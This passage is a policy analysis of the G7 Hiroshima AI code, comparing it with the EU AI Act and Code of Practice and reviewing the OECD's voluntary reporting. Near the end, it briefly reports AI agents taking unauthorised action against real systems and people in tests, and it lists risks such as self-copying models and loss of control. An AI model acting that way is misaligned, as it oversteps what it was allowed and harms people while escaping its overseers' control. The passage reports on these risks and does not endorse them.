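For governments with these preferences, the G7 code could be as much international regulation as they wanted. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, used this as an argument against the EU in December 2024, when independent experts were drafting the EU Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Heiber and Torres (2024), writing for the Chamber, complained that the draft "diverges" from the G7 code, "which reflects an internationally agreed upon approach". They warned that such differences would fragment global standards and make it harder for companies to operate across borders. They urged American policymakers to press for an approach in line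 with what "the EU itself agreed to via the G7".

Most of the Chamber's other complaints concerned the AI Act. It said that the draft went beyond the law by requiring companies to publish too much and by providing for tests by the Commission's AI Office and unspecified third parties. It feared that companies would have to reveal trade secrets and that the AI Office could not keep sensitive information safe. It also objected to lighter requirements for smaller firms, because it thought rules should depend on an application's risk rather than the company's size.

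The complaint about the G7 code is weaker than it sounds, because Heiber and Torres did not name any action in the code that the EU draft contradicted. The code recommends independent external testing, public reports on new models and sharing safety information with governments. A company could follow stricter versions of these recommendations without breaking the code. The Chamber's better argument is that a company that has built its procedures around one text may have to do a lot of extra work to satisfy a more detailed one.

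The Commission does not seem to have answered the Chamber directly, but its earlier statements contain an answer. Breton gave the bluntest version in June 2023, when the planned code was still a two-page briefing. In an interview that Digital Watch translated, he said the code was "for all the countries that are lagging behind", including the United States, and that they should adopt the basic principles behind the AI Act. On this view, the code sets a minimum for other countries without limiting how far the EU can go. The G7 text supports the second point. In it, the G7 leaves each jurisdiction free to implement the actions in its own way and asks companies to follow them while governments develop more lasting and detailed rules.

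The EU Code of Practice is also voluntary. Companies that do not sign it are still bound by the AI Act but can show that they comply in another way (Chatham House, *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025)). When the final version came out in July 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said it had been designed with companies and others in the field and was "aligned with their needs" (ANSA (2025)).

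European politicians disagreed about whether the drafts exceeded the law. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the European Parliament who was helping to monitor the Act, agreed with the Chamber that they did. She wanted the EU to suspend the next parts of the Act until the code was fixed, according to *Pause EU AI Act implementation and fix 'bad' code of practice* (Hersey, 2025).

Members who had negotiated the Act made the opposite complaint in March 2025, that the drafts had made the assessment of some risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary", ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) cited rulings of the EU's highest court that only the legislature can adopt the essential rules on a subject. That principle would prevent a code of practice from adding important new duties as well as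 from removing those the legislature chose to impose.

The American government joined the dispute through its mission to the EU, which sent the Commission a letter opposing the EU Code of Practice. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported the letter in April 2025.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about principle. A voluntary code will not give an injured person the right to go to court, however well companies behave under it. Much of the rest depends on three questions of fact.

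- **Did companies act on the G7 code?** If they tested their models more thoroughly or published more because of it, the code gave people some protection before the law applied. If they only described what they were already doing, the critics who called self-regulation insufficient were right about the waiting period too.
- **How much of the AI Act did it anticipate?** Breton thought that the code would rest on the same principles as the Act, while the Chamber saw a wide gap between the code and the EU's detailed requirements. A company could use the code to prepare for the law only to the extent that the two ask for the same things.
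- **Did it change the law?** It did not keep binding duties for foundation models out of the December 2023 agreement. But governments can also weaken a law after passing it, by amending it or delaying its deadlines, and Benifei's condition would apply to that as well.

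## What happened after 2023: the texts, the companies and the dates

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, 21 months after the G7 leaders endorsed their code of conduct. A company that followed the code in the meantime would have done part of the work that the Act now requires. But by then only about 20 organisations had reported on how they applied the code, and nobody checked their reports.

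### How close the code came to the AI Act

Article 53 of the Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models in general, and Article 55 adds more for the most powerful ones. The G7 code deals with the same subjects, usually in looser terms:

| Subject | G7 code | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test before and after release, partly through independent outsiders | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and reduce systemic risks (most powerful models only) |
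| Incidents | Share information with companies, governments and researchers | Report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay (most powerful models only) |
| Security | Protect systems, above all model weights, from intruders and disloyal staff | Protect the model and the hardware it runs on (most powerful models only) |
| Transparency | Publish a report with each significant new release | Keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content |
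| Copyright | Put safeguards in place for intellectual property | Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' refusals to let others mine their works |

By August 2025, a developer that took the G7 code seriously would have had people testing its models, good protection for the weights and some routine for handling incidents. It could still have lacked a public summary of its training content and a copyright policy that satisfies EU law. Training data was also one of the subjects on which the G7 softened its draft in October 2023.

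*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) compares the transparency requirements of six government policies by counting how many of 100 possible disclosures about a model each policy required developers to make. For the AI Act, it uses the compromise text that the Council circulated in January 2024, before formal adoption.

| What the developer discloses | G7 code | AI Act |
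|---|---|---|
| Upstream: the data, labour and computing power behind the model | 0 | 9 |
| Model: its properties, capabilities, limits, risks and tests | 7 | 13 |
| Downstream: its distribution, use and effects | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 30 |

Ten of the G7 code's twelve requirements also appear in the Act, according to the item-by-item results. The other two are evaluations of unintentional harm and a policy for protecting users' data. Most of what a company disclosed under the code would therefore have helped it prepare for the Act, but would have covered only a third of the Act's list. The code would not have required the company to disclose its data sources, its energy use or the computing power it used for training.

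The count is rough because one person coded each policy and Bommasani and colleagues gave credit only for explicit requirements. For example, the G7 code scored nothing for the detection of AI-generated content, although its seventh action is about watermarks and similar marks. The count also doesn't reflect who receives the information. The G7 wanted developers to inform the public, but much of the Act's documentation goes to authorities or to other companies, so a developer could not simply use the same report for both.

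The two texts are closest in how they describe the dangers of powerful models, and the EU seems to have taken this wording from the G7. Recital 110 of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, lists risks that "international approaches" have identified. Most of them are also on the G7 code's list, including models that copy themselves or train other models. The recital's list ends with a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", an odd phrase that is also in the G7 code. So despite the Commission's assurance of "no impact", the G7's work evidently influenced the Act a little, at least in the preamble. Part of the list is older than both texts, because the White House had already included self-copying models in the voluntary commitments it agreed with American companies in July 2023.

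Under Article 56, which does not name the G7, the AI Office must also take "international approaches" into account when it encourages codes of practice. The EU Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models. The EU code is much more specific than the G7 code. Companies that sign the safety chapter have between two and fifteen days to first report a serious incident, depending on the harm, while the G7 set no deadline. They must always analyse four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Bias and discrimination, which the G7 code lists, are not among the four.

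The US Chamber of Commerce had complained about this extra detail, but the detail also made the EU code a better guide to the law. From July 2025, a company preparing for the Act had little reason to use the G7 code instead.

### No signatories, then a questionnaire

Von der Leyen had asked developers to sign the G7 code, but neither the Commission nor the G7 seems to have announced any first signatories. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that companies had not signed up to the code, though they had signed up to national commitments. By then, 15 companies had accepted the White House's commitments and 22 organisations had signed a voluntary Canadian code.

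The American commitments and the Canadian code were both openly stopgaps. The American commitments were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the Canadian government wanted companies to follow its code ahead of a planned AI law. That bill lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law. The AI Act could also have failed in 2023, when the Commission was making its case for the G7 code.

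In 2024 G7 members asked the OECD for ways to monitor how organisations applied the code, in line with their ministers' March declaration in Trento, Italy, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). After a pilot, the OECD launched its questionnaire-based reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 developers that had committed to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The G7 did not collect signatures for the code, so this is the closest thing to a list of first signatories, although the companies promised only to answer questions about the code, not to follow it.

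The questionnaire covers how an organisation identifies risks, secures its systems, informs the public, governs itself, marks AI-generated content, invests in safety research and serves wider human interests (CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*). In the first version, organisations answered in their own words. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 20 participants by June 2025 and only 25 by 1 May 2026.

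Later that month the OECD launched a second version with multiple-choice answers, aimed especially at small and medium-sized firms. It has separate questions for model developers, application builders and deployers, and it covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it (OECD (2026)).

By 30 November 2026, 35 organisations had published reports under the second version. With the 25 earlier reports, the OECD's list had 60 reports from about 44 organisations. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported under both versions. Amazon, which had reported under the first version, and the French developer Mistral AI had both pledged to use the second, but neither had a new report on the list by that date.

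The growth is weaker evidence of the code's success than it seems. Ten of the 19 newcomers are French, including the operator of the Paris metro, in a year when France held the G7 presidency and the OECD launched the new version in Paris. A preparatory school in South Korea has reported twice. The G7 wrote the code for developers of the most advanced AI systems, but most of these organisations do not develop such systems. Their reports may well be useful to customers, but they cannot show whether the code made powerful models safer.

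### What the reports can and cannot establish

The OECD analysed the first reports in September 2025 and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing and AI-based tools (EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*). This is mildly encouraging, but the finding relies on the organisations' own descriptions, and there were no comparable reports from before the code. Several of the companies had also promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models, so they might have done the same work without the G7 code.

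The OECD says that it does not review or verify reports before publishing them, and that a listing does not certify that an organisation complies with the code. It also says that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework, so a company cannot use its report as proof that it obeys the AI Act.

The OECD framework works like self-assessment, one of the four monitoring options in the Commission's 2023 survey. It looks like another of the options, oversight by an international organisation, because the OECD writes the questions and publishes the answers, but the companies assess themselves. EY proposed combining self-assessment with outside checks, which the G7 has not added.

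That step matters because companies choose what to disclose. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". The study searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk, and compared the results with the judgments of 272 experts. It did not analyse the OECD reports. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities or the race to deploy AI at the expense of safety, which the experts considered among the most severe risks.

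The sample omits several leading developers because the researchers chose companies by stock market value and some developers were not listed at the time. Companies may also disclose risks in the OECD's questionnaire that they would leave out of their annual reports. Still, the pattern is a good reason to doubt that companies left to themselves will say much about the worst risks. Saeri and colleagues recommend that reporting frameworks ask each company which risks it faces and which measures address them.

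Climate disclosure is also the best argument that voluntary reporting can lead to binding rules. Companies at first reported on climate risk in their own formats. A common framework followed in 2017, and regulators later built mandatory standards on it. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, the companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. With AI, the EU made binding rules first. The AI Act became law in August 2024, six months before the first G7 questionnaire, so EU lawmakers could not learn from the answers.

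### How long the gap lasted

The length of the gap depends on which date counts as its end:

| Date | What changes under the AI Act | Months since the G7 code | Reports the OECD had published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on certain uses of AI apply | 15 | 0 |
| 2 August 2025 | The rules for general-purpose AI models apply | 21 | 20 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those rules for new models | 33 | 25 |
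| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply | 45 | 60 by 30 November 2026 |

Vestager was right in May 2023 to expect a long wait, and her estimate of two and a half to three years at best was a good one. It meant a date between the end of November 2025 and the end of May 2026. The rules for AI models began to apply about four months before that period, because legislators gave them an earlier date than most of the Act. The Commission's power to enforce them took effect about two months after it.

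The G7 moved slowly while the model rules were pending. It took five months to get from Vestager's announcement to a finished code, and another 15 months to give companies a common way of reporting on it. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI published their first reports on 15 April 2025, less than four months before the model rules applied. Only a third of the 60 reports came out before the rules applied, and more than half came out after the Commission had gained its enforcement powers. Companies may have followed the code without reporting on it, but outsiders could not tell.

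For high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, the wait could be much longer. Most of these rules were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, 49 and 57 months after the G7 code. The code is of little help here because it concerns the development of advanced systems, while the high-risk rules depend mainly on what a system is for. Breton's AI Pact, which included banks and healthcare companies, was a better fit for these rules.

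Critics have also used the delays as an argument against the law. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that the Act's implementation has been "repeatedly delayed" and that enforcing it against the leading developers is politically fragile, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

Most other places have no comparable law to wait for. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host none of the leading developers. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. The study leaves out China and the United States, where California passed a law in 2025 with duties for developers of the most advanced models. But for much of the world, a voluntary text is still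 the main option available, which supports the Commission's description of the G7 code as a complement to the Act.

It is disputed whether the Act's rules will spread beyond Europe by themselves. Schwab and colleagues discuss the argument that they may not, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the full European paperwork only for European customers. Treating European customers separately was more expensive under the EU's data protection law, because companies had to rebuild the systems that handled the data. The counterargument is that the safety measures in the EU Code of Practice apply to the model itself. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so a company that signs the code will probably apply the measures worldwide. This counterargument is stronger for testing and security than for transparency, since a company can easily withhold documents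 outside Europe.

### The G7's work in 2025 and 2026

During Canada's presidency in 2025, the G7 focused more on using AI than on restraining it. The leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity in June (CADE's *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity*). In December, the digital ministers treated AI under the heading of growth, according to the summary of their *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025).

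Safety returned to the G7's agenda under France's presidency in 2026, though cautiously at first. Meeting in Paris on 29 May, the G7 ministers commended the revised reporting framework and called for a "pro-innovation approach" to risks such as the use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons. Their declaration mentions neither the code nor the AI Act. The EU took part as a member (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting*, 2026). At the Evian summit in June, the leaders pledged to coordinate more closely on advanced AI and discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models (iTnews, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*).

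In July the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each described AI agents that had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone recorded 19 such events, according to Schwab and colleagues. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an organisation to tackle AI safety (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

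The digital ministers met again by video on 20 October 2026, with the EU taking part. The French chair then issued a statement, which carries less weight than a joint declaration. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) describes it in detail in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. Unlike the May declaration, the statement refers to unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before putting a model on the market, and the statement calls for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. It mentions a dedicated high-level group as one option, but the ministers did not decide to create it.

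They preferred to use existing work, including the OECD framework and the work of the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC and ETSI. The Commission has asked CEN-CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act. This gives the EU some influence over what the G7 does next, although a chair's statement does not show what the Commission argued for.

The Commission also has powers over incident reporting that it lacked in 2023. In the EU, developers of the most powerful models must now report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that do not. Sharing information about incidents was the fourth action in the G7 code, but three years later the ministers were still discussing how to do it, with developers cooperating voluntarily.
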